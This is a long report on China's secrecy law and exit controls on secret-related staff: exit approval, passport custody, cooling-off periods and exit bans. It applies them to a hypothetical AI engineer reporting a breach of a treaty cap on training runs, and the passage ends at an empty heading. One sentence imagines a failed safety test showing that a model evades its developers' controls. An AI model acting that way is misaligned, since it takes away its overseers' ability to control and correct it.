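# China's secret-related personnel rules and exit controls on technology workers

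## The four controls on leaving China and the question they raise

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets (the State Secrets Law) requires people whose work gives them access to state secrets to get permission before going abroad, and some restrictions continue after they leave the job. Other laws let the authorities stop almost anyone at the border. Since 2025, journalists have reported similar restrictions on staff at private AI companies, including DeepSeek. Since 15 September 2026, a State Council regulation, Order 841, has allowed exit bans for breaches of technology-export rules. These controls matter for AI governance because an international agreement on AI may depend partly on insiders willing to report violations of it.

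Suppose China has signed an agreement that caps the size of AI training runs, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model. An engineer at a Chinese AI company is working on a run that exceeds the cap and wants to tell the body that checks compliance, which has foreign staff and offices abroad.

That body would first want facts it could check: where the run is taking place, when it started, how many chips it uses, and who approved it. Logs or purchase orders would be more useful than a spoken account, because inspectors could compare them with what China had declared. The body would probably also want to question the engineer at length, more than once, and somewhere the engineer could speak freely, which likely means outside China. An anonymous tip may be enough to start an inquiry, but the body will want to know who its witness is before it accuses a government of cheating.

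### US–China AI talks as of December 2026

The engineer's case is hypothetical. As of early December 2026, no public agreement gives foreign verifiers a role in checking AI development in China. This is an inference from Beijing's and Washington's announcements, which leave little doubt, though neither government has said so outright.

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and it was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two sides planned to share testing methods and have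 a direct way of alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

In mid-November, neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. Even a fully working channel would not help the engineer much. It is meant to let one government warn the other about its own models, but the engineer has something to report that the employer, and perhaps the government, would rather keep quiet. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cited, thought cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that wasn't sensitive. Such exchanges would exclude the size and location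 of an undeclared training run, which are highly sensitive.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later, Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, as jacquesthibs noted in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

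The most specific result was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, but did not say there how either side would check the other. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

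Verification itself is still at the research stage. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, explores what the two countries could verify together and where the limits lie. It says verification could widen cooperation, which suggests that no such arrangement exists yet.

### What the engineer would meet on the way out

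Whether an agreement of this kind could rely on insiders depends in part on whether they can leave China. For an engineer, that depends largely on their post. A state secret is a matter of national security or interests that officials have classified by legal procedure and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. People whose posts involve state secrets are secret-related personnel (涉密人员), and the law grades them as core, important or general.

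If the engineer is one of them, the first obstacle is **exit approval**, the permission a person needs before travelling abroad. Article 45 of the current State Secrets Law leaves the decision to "relevant departments", without naming them. They must refuse if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause serious loss to national interests. The article, a single sentence, sets no deadline for the decision and provides no appeal.

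Even with permission to travel, the engineer may not have their passport. Under **passport custody**, an employer or authority holds a person's passport and releases it for approved trips. The articles of the State Secrets Law on secret-related personnel do not mention passports, so custody has to rest on other rules or on company policy. This makes it the easiest of the controls for a private firm to copy, with or without an official instruction.

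The engineer would still face restrictions after resigning. Under Article 46, people who leave secret-related posts go through a **cooling-off period** (脱密期), during which they may not take jobs or travel abroad in breach of the rules. The Chinese term refers to the person's separation from secrets, not to the declassification of documents, which can take much longer. By default, a top-secret matter can stay classified for up to thirty years. After the cooling-off period, an engineer may therefore be free to travel but still have a legal duty to keep silent, which Article 46 states expressly.

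Unlike the restrictions above, an **exit ban** (不准出境) need not arise from a person's job. A competent authority decides that a named person may not leave, and border officers stop that person from departing. A ban can apply to an engineer who has never held a secret-related post, and to foreigners as well as Chinese citizens. Some people learn of a ban only when they reach passport control.

| Control | Who imposes it | On whom | For how long |
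|---|---|---|---|
| Exit approval | "Relevant departments", which Article 45 does not name | Secret-related personnel | As long as they hold the post, for travel abroad |
| Passport custody | An employer or authority | Staff under secrecy or personnel rules; at some private firms, according to press reports, AI staff | As long as the holder keeps the passport, with release for approved trips |
| Cooling-off period | The former employer, under secrecy rules | People who have left a secret-related post | A limited period; Article 46 does not fix its length |
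| Exit ban | A competent authority, with border officers to enforce it | Any person whom a legal ground for a ban covers | Until the ban expires or the authority lifts it |

The controls can overlap. An engineer who resigns from a secret-related post could be in a cooling-off period and under an exit ban while the former employer holds their passport. If nobody has designated the post as secret-related, however, the State Secrets Law does not require exit approval, and a company that holds the engineer's passport anyway needs another source of authority.

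### The institutions

Five state bodies share the work of running these controls.

- The **State Council** is China's cabinet. It issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws passed by the legislature, and Order 841 is one of these.
- The **National Administration of State Secrets Protection** directs secrecy work across the country, writes the detailed rules and inspects compliance. When investigators in a leak case need to know whether something was a state secret, this agency or its provincial counterpart decides.
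- The **National Immigration Administration** runs border inspection and oversees the issue of ordinary passports. Its officers are the ones who turn a traveller back.
- The **Ministry of Commerce** administers controls on technology exports. Its concern is controlled technology, meaning technology whose transfer abroad China prohibits or licenses, whether or not it is secret.
- The **Ministry of State Security** is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, and it investigates suspected leaks to foreign bodies.

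Since 2024, Article 3 of the State Secrets Law has placed secrecy work under a central Communist Party body. *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, a client note from the American law firm WilmerHale, describes this body as in charge of determining what constitutes a state secret, which goes further than the law's text. Article 3 gives the Party body responsibility for national strategy and major policy, while Article 15 leaves the scope of state secrets to the secrecy administration, alone or together with other central agencies, and to the Central Military Commission for military matters. Because the Party body leads the whole system, it can no doubt settle any particular question, but the agencies hold the formal power to define the scope of state secrets.

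The employer sits below the agencies and may be the institution that matters most to the engineer day to day. Employers covered by the law must keep a management system for their secret-related staff and supervise them regularly. WilmerHale reads the revised law as obliging every organisation to set up a secrecy office or name a responsible person, whoever owns it and whether or not it is likely to see state secrets. The Chinese text seems narrower. Article 8 places this duty on "organs and units" (机关、单位), which Article 7 defines as state organs and units that involve state secrets. Under that definition, private ownership does not exempt an AI company, but a company that handles no state secrets has no secret-related staff to manage. Article 5 still gives all organisations and citizens a general duty to keep state secrets.

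### The State Secrets Law from 1988 to 2024

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the State Secrets Law on 5 September 1988 and has revised it twice. It passed the first revision on 29 April 2010, which took effect that October. It passed the second on 27 February 2024, which took effect on 1 May, as China Justice Observer's *China Revises State Secrets Protection Law* records.

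The rule that secret-related personnel need approval to travel abroad is at least sixteen years old, though legal commentary can make it seem to date from 2024. WilmerHale writes that people with access to classified information "are now required to obtain approval before traveling overseas", and cites Article 46 of the 2024 text. But the rule already appears as Article 37 in the English translation in Human Rights in China's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2010), along with the three grades of personnel and a period of restrictions for those who leave. NPC Observer, a website that follows the Chinese legislature, has set the 2010 and 2024 texts side by side in Chinese, and Article 37 of the old law matches Article 45 of the new one character for character.

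In 2024 legislators did change the rule for people who have left their posts. The 2010 article on the cooling-off period barred them from taking jobs in breach of the rules and from disclosing secrets. The 2024 version adds 出境 ("leave the country"), so it also forbids travel abroad in breach of the rules. The confusion may come from the drafting history. The October 2023 draft, which NPC Observer prints between the two laws, put exit approval and the cooling-off period in one article, and the final text separated them again.

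The addition may have changed less in practice than on paper. The 2010 law already required people in their cooling-off period to meet their secrecy obligations "in accordance with regulations", and lower-level rules could have restricted travel under that heading. WilmerHale notes that travel restrictions on retired senior Party officials are longstanding. Still, an engineer who resigned in 2012 could have argued that the statute limited new jobs and disclosure but did not mention travel, an argument that is no longer available to an engineer who resigns today.

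The 2024 revision also tightened the rules surrounding the cooling-off period. Employers must now remind departing staff of their duties and take back any secret materials. If a former employee seriously breaks the rules, the employer must promptly report it to the secrecy administration at the same level of government, which takes action together with other departments. A former employer who learns of an unauthorised trip by the engineer may therefore have a legal duty to report it.

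One change that favours staff is that Article 43 now provides for benefits or compensation, under state rules, when secrecy requirements restrict the lawful rights of secret-related personnel. The October 2023 draft had no such provision, so legislators added it in the last few months before the vote. The provision does not let staff refuse the restrictions.

The 2024 revision kept Article 2's definition of a state secret and the list of fields in which officials may classify information as they were in 2010. The list includes "secret matters concerning science and technology." That entry gives officials a basis for classifying work at an AI company, though the information must also meet the law's test of possible harm to national security and interests.

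## When AI work is a state secret

An engineer at an AI company can know sensitive information without knowing any state secrets, because Article 2 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (保守国家秘密法, 2024) requires that the information also be classified. Officials do much of this classifying where the engineer cannot see it, using lists that most people cannot read.

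### The legal test

Article 13 names six fields in which officials may classify matters: major state decisions, defence, foreign affairs, economic and social development, science and technology, and security work together with criminal investigation. The national secrecy administration can add others. The threshold for harm is low, since officials must classify a secret matter in these fields if a leak might damage the country's security and interests in politics, the economy, defence, diplomacy or a similar area. The foreign affairs field also covers matters that China has promised another party to keep confidential. A confidential annex to an AI agreement could fall under it, whatever the annex's technical content.

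A state secret's level depends on how much harm a leak would do. English translations differ on the names of the two lower levels, so the Chinese terms are more reliable.

| Level | Harm from a leak | Longest default term | State organs that may classify at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (绝密) | Especially serious | 30 years | Central and provincial |
| Highly secret (机密) | Serious | 20 years | Central, provincial and city-level |
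| Secret (秘密) | Harm of a lesser degree | 10 years | Central, provincial and city-level |

These organs can authorise others to classify, and the police and state security organs have their own classification powers within their work. A unit may extend a classification term before it expires, and an official list can set an indefinite term, under the National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *Provisions on the Administration of Classification* (国家秘密定密管理规定, 2025), in force since 1 May 2025.

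In an ordinary case, the employee handling a matter proposes its secrecy level, how long it should stay secret and who may know it. The head of the unit, or someone the head has designated, then approves the proposal. The unit keeps a written record of who proposed it, who approved it and on what basis. If an official list covers the matter, the level must match the list. The unit then marks the document with the level, a star and the term. For example, a highly secret file with a 20-year term might be marked 机密★20年.

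Staff face discipline for classifying too much or too little if serious consequences follow. In practice, classifying too little is probably riskier for them, because a leak of something nobody classified is an obvious failure, while needless secrecy seldom causes a visible one. A cautious official therefore has reason to classify when in doubt.

### Matters that no list covers

AI developers regularly produce things that the official lists of secret matters are unlikely to cover. Under Article 25 of the State Council's implementing regulations (保守国家秘密法实施条例, 2024), if a matter meets the law's test for a state secret but is not on any list, the unit provisionally sets its secrecy level, how long it stays secret and who may know about it. The unit must start protecting the matter and, within 10 working days of setting the provisional level, report it.

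Proposals to classify something as top secret go to the national secrecy administration, as do all proposals from central state organs. Other units send proposals for the two lower levels to the provincial administration. Whichever administration receives the report has another 10 working days to decide. An engineer could therefore work for up to about four weeks with material that the employer has to protect as a secret even though nobody has confirmed its status.

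The 2025 rules add a similar procedure for data that becomes sensitive only in combination. When a collection of data reaches a certain precision or scale and meets the law's test, but no list covers it, the unit must protect it and then report it to the central agency for that field. The secrecy administration did not define the precision or scale, and this procedure has no deadline. It could matter a good deal to the engineer. Electricity bills, chip deliveries and staff rosters may each be harmless, but a file that combines them could show where a company is training a model and how large the run is, which a foreign verifier would want to know.

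Secrecy officials have also signalled that they expect their work to expand. In *Guarding State Secrets Has No "Outsiders"* (保守国家秘密，没有"局外人"), a public-awareness article in a secrecy outlet, Ren Kai (任凯, 2026) wrote that secrecy work should extend to every field that national security reaches. The article has no legal force, but it fits a system in which a matter doesn't go unprotected just because the lists omit it.

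### The rules for science and technology

The more specific rules for research are older than today's language models. In 2015 the Ministry of Science and Technology and the secrecy administration issued the *Provisions on Secrecy in Science and Technology* (科学技术保密规定). Article 9 requires classification of a scientific or technical matter that bears on national security and interests if a leak could have any one of four effects:

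- It could weaken China's defence or public security.
- It could make Chinese science and technology less competitive internationally.
- It could hold back long-term economic and social development.
- It could harm the country's reputation, rights or foreign relations.

Leading AI work meets the competitiveness test more easily than the others. A training method that puts a Chinese company ahead of foreign rivals is valuable partly because the rivals don't have it, so officials could argue that its loss would make China less competitive. They would still have to show a link to national security and interests, but that is unlikely to be hard in AI.

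Article 19 lists what a classification should protect, including the goals, technical route and progress of classified projects, and key know-how, parameters and processes. The Chinese word for parameters, 参数, is also the ordinary word for the numbers inside a neural network. The drafters presumably had industrial and laboratory settings in mind in 2015, but an official could use the wording to classify a model.

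The same rules also limit what officials can classify. They may not classify technology that is already public in China or abroad, or whose circulation they cannot effectively control. They also may not classify technology that is not internationally competitive and has no bearing on defence or public security. Research should be top secret only if a leak would do especially serious harm. Separate rules govern defence technology.

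The Ministry of Science and Technology's standard for grading technical reports (科技报告保密等级代码与标识) has a "restricted" class (限制级) below the state-secret levels for reports that contain know-how or sensitive information. These reports have limited circulation but are not state secrets.

### How a private company comes under the law

A private company most clearly becomes one of the "organs and units" that the law covers when it takes on a **classified contract**. A state organ that commissions classified work must set the work's classification level, sign confidentiality agreements with the company and the individuals involved, and supervise the work throughout. The implementing regulations also require the company to have existed as a legal person in China for at least a year, with no criminal record and no leak in the past year, and the staff on the work must normally be Chinese nationals.

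Some work also requires a secrecy licence (保密资质), including weapons research and production, construction of classified military facilities and integration of classified information systems. An AI company that installed its model on a classified government network would probably need one. If it only analysed classified documents for a ministry, the ministry might be able to hire it after checking its competence and ability to keep secrets.

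A company can also receive **delegated authority to classify**. The delegation must be in writing, and the company cannot pass it on. Under the 2025 rules it normally lasts no more than five years. An organ can grant it to a unit that frequently produces secrets in the organ's field, defined as an average of at least six new state secrets a year over the past three years. Few AI companies are likely to meet that standard unless they do a lot of government work. An organ can also delegate authority over specific matters to a contractor doing its classified work, with no minimum number of secrets. Where a company has no superior body or no clear regulator, the national or provincial secrecy administration can grant the authority.

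**Derivative classification** (派生定密) needs no such authority. It applies when a unit carries out or handles something that another unit has already classified. The new material takes the original's level if it is identical to the original, includes its marked secret points, or summarises, compiles or elaborates its content. The unit that classified the original can also expressly require classification. For example, if the military gave a company a classified specification for a model, the company's detailed test plan would elaborate that specification, so the company would have to classify the plan at the same level.

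The 2025 rules limit derivative classification to material that summarises, compiles or elaborates on classified content. If the team on the military contract found a general way to make training cheaper, the contract alone would not make that method a state secret. Colleagues who work only on the company's consumer chatbot would not count as secret-related personnel unless they had access to secrets in some other way.

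A company might also create a matter that ought to be secret while working without a government contract. Under the 2015 rules, a unit that lacks authority to classify such a matter must protect it and ask a superior body to decide. If it has no superior, it asks the regulator for its field or, if there is none, the provincial science and technology department. Individuals must submit their own finished results to that department after tests have shown the results to be mature and reliable.

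It is unclear how far this binds a private AI company with no state work. The 2015 provisions apply to units and individuals that "involve" state secrets in science and technology, but the submission is supposed to settle whether a new result is such a secret. A company could reasonably think it had nothing to submit, but officials who disagreed would have a basis in the text for telling it to submit.

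### Whether an engineer could know what is covered

Article 15 of the law provides for the detailed lists of state secrets to be published only "within a relevant scope" (在有关范围内). Each list has a main text describing the secrets in a field and a catalogue giving the name, level, term and permitted readers of each item. Under the 2025 rules, the contents of a list can themselves be a state secret. An engineer may therefore be unable to read the rule that determines whether a piece of information is secret.

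Engineers in a unit with classification authority should have a more useful guide, because the unit has to keep a table of the secrets it produces, showing which department or post each one comes from. An engineer at a company without that authority has to rely on other signs, such as a label on a file, a written notice or a confidentiality agreement. On a classified research project, the project leader and each researcher are supposed to sign a secrecy undertaking. An engineer who has signed one has fair warning about the project, though perhaps not about every fact connected with it.

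Information without these signs may still be secret. A unit may have failed to label a document or may still be waiting for a decision on an unclear matter, and the secrecy administration may rule on the information only after a leak. Units can use formal procedures to settle doubts beforehand, but neither the law nor the implementing regulations give an individual employee a way to request a ruling. In practice the engineer would have to ask the employer, and asking whether the size of a particular training run is secret could reveal the engineer's plans.

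The reasons companies reportedly give their staff also don't settle whether AI work is a state secret. Employers have asked AI researchers to hand over their passports because their work might expose them to information that officials could class as a state or commercial secret, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, which relied on a Bloomberg report. An earlier account of DeepSeek holding passports, quoted by Firstpost, referred to "trade secrets or even state secrets". The distinction matters legally because access to commercial secrets does not trigger the exit-approval rule.

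### Work secrets, commercial secrets and controlled technology

China restricts several other kinds of information under separate rules, and each has its own test.

| Category | What puts information in it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| State secret | Possible harm to national security or interests, and classification by legal procedure | A unit with authority, or one handling an existing secret |
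| Work secret (工作秘密) | A state organ or a unit covered by the law produced or obtained it in its work, and a leak would have some adverse effect | The organ or unit, under lists from central agencies |
| Commercial secret | It is not public, has commercial value, and its holder takes steps to protect it | The holder in the first place, and a regulator or court in a dispute |
| Controlled technology | It appears in the technology-export catalogue or on a dual-use list | The Ministry of Commerce, with other agencies |

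**Work secrets** mostly concern officials. Article 64 of the law requires organs and units to protect them and leaves the details to separate rules. The commentator Geotechnopolit argues in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* that the provision is aimed at government staff, and points out that the term was already in the 2005 Civil Servant Law. That reading fits the text, which imposes no general duty on the public. But the engineer could still be affected. A regulator's unpublished note on the company's training run could be a work secret, so the engineer's copy of the note would be riskier than their own knowledge of the run. Geotechnopolit also notes that the 2023 Anti-Espionage Law requires ordinary citizens to protect work secrets about counter-espionage.

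Most of what an AI company keeps confidential is probably a **commercial secret**. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Provisions on the Protection of Commercial Secrets* (商业秘密保护规定, 2026), in force since 1 June, expressly cover data, algorithms and code. Interim results and data from failed experiments can also qualify.

These provisions have an exception that could protect a whistleblower. Disclosing a commercial secret to a state organ or a statutory body with administrative functions is generally not an infringement if the person does so lawfully, to expose wrongdoing or to protect national security or the public interest. In a Chinese regulation, "state organ" and "statutory body" almost certainly mean Chinese bodies, so the exception could cover a report to the Ministry of Science and Technology but not the same report to a foreign verifier.

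The 2025 classification rules forbid officials to classify a commercial secret as a state secret, but the 2026 provisions apply the State Secrets Law to business information that "belongs to" state secrets. The two are compatible if a matter whose loss would hurt only the company stays commercial, while one that meets the national-security test stops being merely commercial once someone classifies it. On that reading, the prohibition would give the engineer little protection, because the officials who apply the test also decide whether a matter is a commercial or a state secret.

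The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology publish a catalogue of controlled technology, which companies may not export or may export only under restrictions. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that two dual-use lists accompany the catalogue.

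In the July 2025 edition, which CSET (2025) also translated, the entry on information processing restricts AI interfaces designed for Chinese and minority languages, and systems that recommend content by learning users' preferences. None of the entry's eighteen points mentions general-purpose language models or their weights. Other entries cover the manufacture, networking and software of supercomputers that perform at least 97 trillion operations per second, which any large AI cluster far exceeds. Those entries control the technology for building and running such machines. The fact that a company has one, or used it for a particular run, is not a technology. But if an engineer handed over network designs or source code to prove that fact, that could be an unlawful export, and so a ground for an exit ban.

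### Four things an engineer might know

The following applications of the rules are inferences. The unpublished lists could change any of them.

**Unreleased model weights** are the numbers that a training run produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. At a private company they are most likely a commercial secret. They would be a state secret if the company had made the model under a classified contract that covered the weights, or if an authorised body had classified them because their loss would harm national security or China's technological position. A model trained on classified documents is a harder case because the company would have to decide whether the weights "summarise" or "compile" those documents, and that question had no settled answer when the rules were written. Once a company has lawfully published a model's weights, officials can no longer classify them.

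**The size of a training run** is ordinarily business information. It could become a state secret if the run belonged to a classified project, since the 2015 rules protect such a project's goals and progress, or if the size revealed an unpublished state plan for computing capacity. An international cap on training runs might make classification more likely, because a figure showing that China had exceeded the cap would affect its foreign relations, which is one of the law's grounds for secrecy. The figure could be a state secret even if China had agreed to declare it confidentially to verifiers, because the ban on classifying information that must be made public would not cover a confidential declaration. China could give verifiers the figure through the official procedure for providing secrets abroad, but an engineer could not use that procedure to disclose it privately.

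**A failed safety test** might show, for example, that a model helps users build weapons or evades its developers' controls. The company could treat the result as a commercial secret, since failed experiments count. The result would be a state secret only if the test was part of classified work or an authorised body found that disclosure could cause a harm described in the law. A result that exposed weaknesses in Chinese infrastructure would probably qualify. One that was merely embarrassing would be less likely to, though officials could cite the 2015 rules, which list harm to the country's reputation. The engineer could respond by citing the 2025 rule that officials may not classify matters the public needs to know about widely. But that rule has no test for when the public needs to know, and the engineer would have to argue the point before the same secrecy authorities.

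**The location of a computing cluster used by the military** is the most likely of the four to be a state secret. Defence is one of the fields listed in the law, but the location would be secret only if a military body or another authorised unit had classified it, or if the company had learned it through classified work. If the cluster is in a commercial data centre, its address may already be public, and officials cannot classify an address that is lawfully public. They could, however, classify the fact that the military uses the building. An engineer might then disclose a state secret by telling a verifier who rents the servers, even if the street address is public.

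## How secret-related personnel are classified and allowed to travel

Article 43 of China's State Secrets Law gives the status of secret-related personnel to people who work in secret-related posts. They need approval to leave the country, even if they rarely see a secret. Learning a state secret does not by itself confer this status. For example, an engineer outside these posts who overhears which ministry rents a computing cluster must keep it secret, but the exit-approval rule does not apply to them.

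### How an employer designates and grades posts

Article 50 of the implementing regulations makes each organ or unit responsible for designating its own secret-related posts but doesn't explain how. The Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping's secrecy forms show how one state research institute does it. A department lists each post's type, secrecy level and the basis for that level, along with the project's name and leader. The department, the personnel office, the secrecy office, the secrecy director and the head of the academy's secrecy leading group all sign the form. The academy has a second form for changing a post's level. Under a similar system, an AI engineer could become secret-related when a classified project started, without changing jobs.

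The law grades secret-related personnel as core, important or general according to how far their work involves secrets, but does not define the grades further. Nanchang Hangkong University's *Provisions on the Secrecy Management of Secret-Related Personnel* (涉密人员保密管理规定, 2018) are more detailed and match the three grades to the three levels of state secret. The university does weapons research, so its rules are probably stricter than those of a civilian employer.

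| Grade | Secrets handled | Examples of posts | Repeat vetting | Monthly allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Top secret | Chief designer of a major weapons programme; key technical staff on a top-secret research project | Every year | 300 yuan |
| Important | Highly secret | Leader or key technical staff of a highly secret research project | Every 3 years | 200 yuan |
| General | Secret | Staff on a key research project at the secret level; managers of classified project funds or files | Every 5 years | 100 yuan |

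Under this scheme, the technical lead on a highly secret military language model would be in the important grade, and the person managing its budget would be in the general grade. Someone who holds two secret-related posts receives the higher of the two grades.

Nanchang defines secret-related personnel more broadly than the law does. Its definition covers everyone who holds, knows or manages state secrets, as well as people still in their cooling-off period. An employer's rules can therefore restrict people who are not covered by a strict reading of the law.

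### Vetting and the signed pledge

Employers must vet candidates before candidates start work in a secret-related post, and cannot appoint anyone who fails. The personnel department runs the check. Candidates must answer truthfully, and their former employers, schools and local authorities must cooperate if asked. The police and state security organs can help if the employer asks.

The regulations do not list what disqualifies a candidate, but Nanchang's rules do. Much of the university's vetting form concerns foreign ties. It asks candidates for:

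- any foreign nationality, permanent residence or long-term residence permit, with the document number;
- the passports and travel permits they hold;
- the nationality, foreign residence rights, employer and political affiliation of family members and other close contacts;
- each private trip abroad, with dates, destination and reason;
- any foreign funding, with the organisation, purpose and amount.

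Candidates fail if they are not Chinese nationals or if they have permanent or long-term residence rights abroad. They also fail if the authorities have recorded them as politically suspect because of close ties to foreign organisations or people with "complex" political backgrounds. The same applies if their spouse has emigrated, or if they have no spouse and all their children have emigrated. Other grounds for rejection include a criminal conviction, drug use, gambling and punishment for certain political protests.

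Many AI researchers have studied or worked abroad. Nanchang's list of disqualifying facts does not include a degree from an American university, but a US green card would disqualify a candidate. If AI companies with classified contracts used similar criteria, they would screen out many of the people who could most easily settle abroad or who already had contacts there.

Successful candidates must receive secrecy training and sign a pledge, which is different from an ordinary confidentiality agreement with a private employer. In Nanchang's version, they promise to obey secrecy law, give truthful personal information, and not copy, keep or disclose secrets improperly. They also agree not to publish anything about undisclosed work without approval, and to accept a cooling-off period when they leave. The signer keeps one of four copies. An engineer in a secret-related post should therefore know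 they have this status, even if they cannot read the lists that determine what is secret.

The regulations require periodic reviews after appointment but do not say how often. Nanchang also reviews staff when they change posts or grades, and may do so when their personal circumstances change significantly. A review may find that a person or their spouse has changed nationality, or that the person has taken foreign funding or hidden facts from the personnel office. If the university then considers the person no longer suitable, it must immediately end their secret-related status and move them to another post. The cooling-off period may still limit their travel.

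In return, Article 55 of the regulations makes employers responsible for providing the benefits or compensation that secret-related staff are due under the law, but neither the law nor the regulations set an amount. Nanchang's allowance of 100 to 300 yuan a month was small even in 2018, and the university pays it only after assessing how well the person has kept their secrecy duties, so it is closer to a bonus for good conduct than to compensation for lost opportunities abroad. The university stops paying the month after the person signs a cooling-off agreement, although the travel restrictions continue.

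### One request to travel

Suppose the engineer works on a classified contract in an important-grade post and wants to visit a sister in Singapore for a week. Under the basic procedure in Article 52 of the regulations, the employer's personnel department and secrecy office give their opinions, and then the authority responsible for approving personnel or foreign-affairs matters decides. The engineer must have a secrecy briefing before leaving and promptly report relevant events abroad.

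Employers' own rules set out the details for a private trip like this one. The surveying academy's *Interim Measures for the Management of Private Trips Abroad* (因私出国（境）管理暂行办法, 2019) are unusually detailed and include the forms. Applicants give their destination, dates, reason for travel and number of private trips already taken that year. To visit a relative, they must also give the relative's name, occupation and country. They also provide a written statement describing their work and access to secrets and promising to obey the rules.

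The applicant's own department gives the first opinion. The academy's secrecy, discipline-inspection and personnel offices then review the request, and the academy leader in charge of secrecy decides. Article 52 requires review by the secrecy and personnel offices, and the academy adds the discipline inspectors, who check for corruption.

Official trips have a different approval process. The Foreign Ministry's explanation of official travel (因公出国管理体制, 2021) describes two separate checks. One covers the purpose of the trip and the make-up of the delegation, and the other covers each traveller's criminal record, work and character. At Nanchang, the level of approval for an official trip depends on the traveller's grade. The head of a college or department can approve trips for general-grade staff. Requests from important-grade staff go through the secrecy office to a university leader. Requests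 from core-grade staff also go to a body outside the university, either its supervising department or the department responsible for the secret matter.

It is less clear who would decide whether the engineer may travel. Article 52 is written for state employers, which have set levels of authority over personnel and foreign affairs, and a private company may have no equivalent. Management might decide for most staff and, for the most sensitive ones, consult the state organ that commissioned the classified work. This would resemble Nanchang's procedure, but the regulations do not specify it.

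#### When officials must refuse

Article 45 of the State Secrets Law requires the officials to refuse travel if they believe it would endanger national security or cause serious loss to national interests. They do not need proof that the engineer plans to disclose anything. A suspicion that the engineer meant to meet a foreign verifier would probably be enough. The article gives no right to travel when the officials see no such danger, so employers can still refuse on other grounds.

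The passport authorities apply almost the same test when they issue passports, but with better safeguards. Article 13 of the Passport Law bars them from issuing a passport if the responsible State Council departments believe the applicant's departure would cause these harms, according to *Passport Law of the People's Republic of China* (2006), a translation posted by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China. Under Article 6, however, refused applicants are entitled to a written explanation and can seek administrative review or sue. The State Secrets Law and its regulations give the engineer none of these rights when an employer or official refuses exit approval.

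The people deciding also risk more by approving a trip than by refusing one. Under Article 67 of the regulations, the responsible managers can be disciplined if a leak occurs and the employer has broken the rules on managing secret-related staff. The academy can also punish people who vet trips carelessly. Neither the regulations nor the academy's rules name a penalty for refusing a harmless trip.

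#### The briefing and the report

If the engineer gets permission, they then receive a secrecy briefing. The academy and Nanchang use forms with nearly identical wording, which suggests a common official template. Travellers must keep to the approved destination, return on time and stay away from "sensitive" countries or regions, which the forms do not name. Travellers investigated by a foreign country's "special agencies", presumably its security services, should stay calm and, in an emergency, report to their organisation or a Chinese embassy or consulate. The traveller and the person who gives the briefing both sign the form.

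The academy also bars staff on private trips from doing official business or accepting money from foreign businesses or from Chinese-funded organisations based abroad. They must check their phones, computers and storage devices for secret material before leaving. They need new approval to change their destination or length of stay, or to move their travel dates by 15 days or more. Without it, an engineer who had permission to visit Singapore could not lawfully add a few days in Geneva to talk to inspectors.

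On return, academy staff must report whether anyone tried to recruit them or anything unusual happened, even if the answer is no. On Nanchang's more pointed form, due within seven working days, travellers must state whether they contacted any foreign organisation or individual without approval, changed route, lost any materials or disclosed secrets. An engineer who had spoken privately with a verifier would have to admit it or lie in a signed statement. The employer might be unable to check the answer at the time, but a false one could be used against the engineer later.

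### How passport custody works

The surveying academy registers certain staff with the exit-entry police and holds their travel documents, which makes it hard for them to go abroad without exit approval.

The academy's 2019 rules require registration for serving managers at division level and above, retired officials at bureau level and above, heads of companies the academy controls, and all secret-related personnel. They also cover other people whose work concerns national security, state assets or industry secrets. The academy gives the police each person's name, sex, date of birth, identity number, registered residence, employer, position and supervising department.

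Someone on the register needs the academy's approval and a letter of consent to take to the exit-entry police before applying for a passport. In 2018, the police began letting residents apply anywhere in their home province but excluded registered state employees and serving soldiers, according to an explanation published by the Panjin city government (八项出入境便利措施内容及解读).

Once the police issue the passport, the academy's personnel office keeps it. The office releases it for an approved trip, and the traveller must return it within ten days of coming home. Staff who look after the passports may not keep their own. The rules also cover permits for Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so a meeting in Hong Kong would need the same approval and release as one in Singapore.

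The academy also normally limits registered staff to one private trip a year and other staff to two. The limit rises to three in special cases, such as when a close relative is working or studying abroad on a state assignment, or someone needs medical treatment there. The academy generally refuses private trips to core secret-related staff. Nanchang is stricter and refuses them to all secret-related staff except in special circumstances.

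These limits go beyond Article 45, which concerns the risk of a particular trip. In effect, the academy's default is to refuse core staff any private travel, whatever the destination or reason. If an AI company adopted the same policy, an engineer in a core post would have little chance of leaving China on a private trip, even with nothing suspicious in their record.

When an employer holds an employee's only passport and refuses to release it, the immediate effect is much the same as an exit ban, although the refusal is not legally one.

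### The legal basis for holding passports

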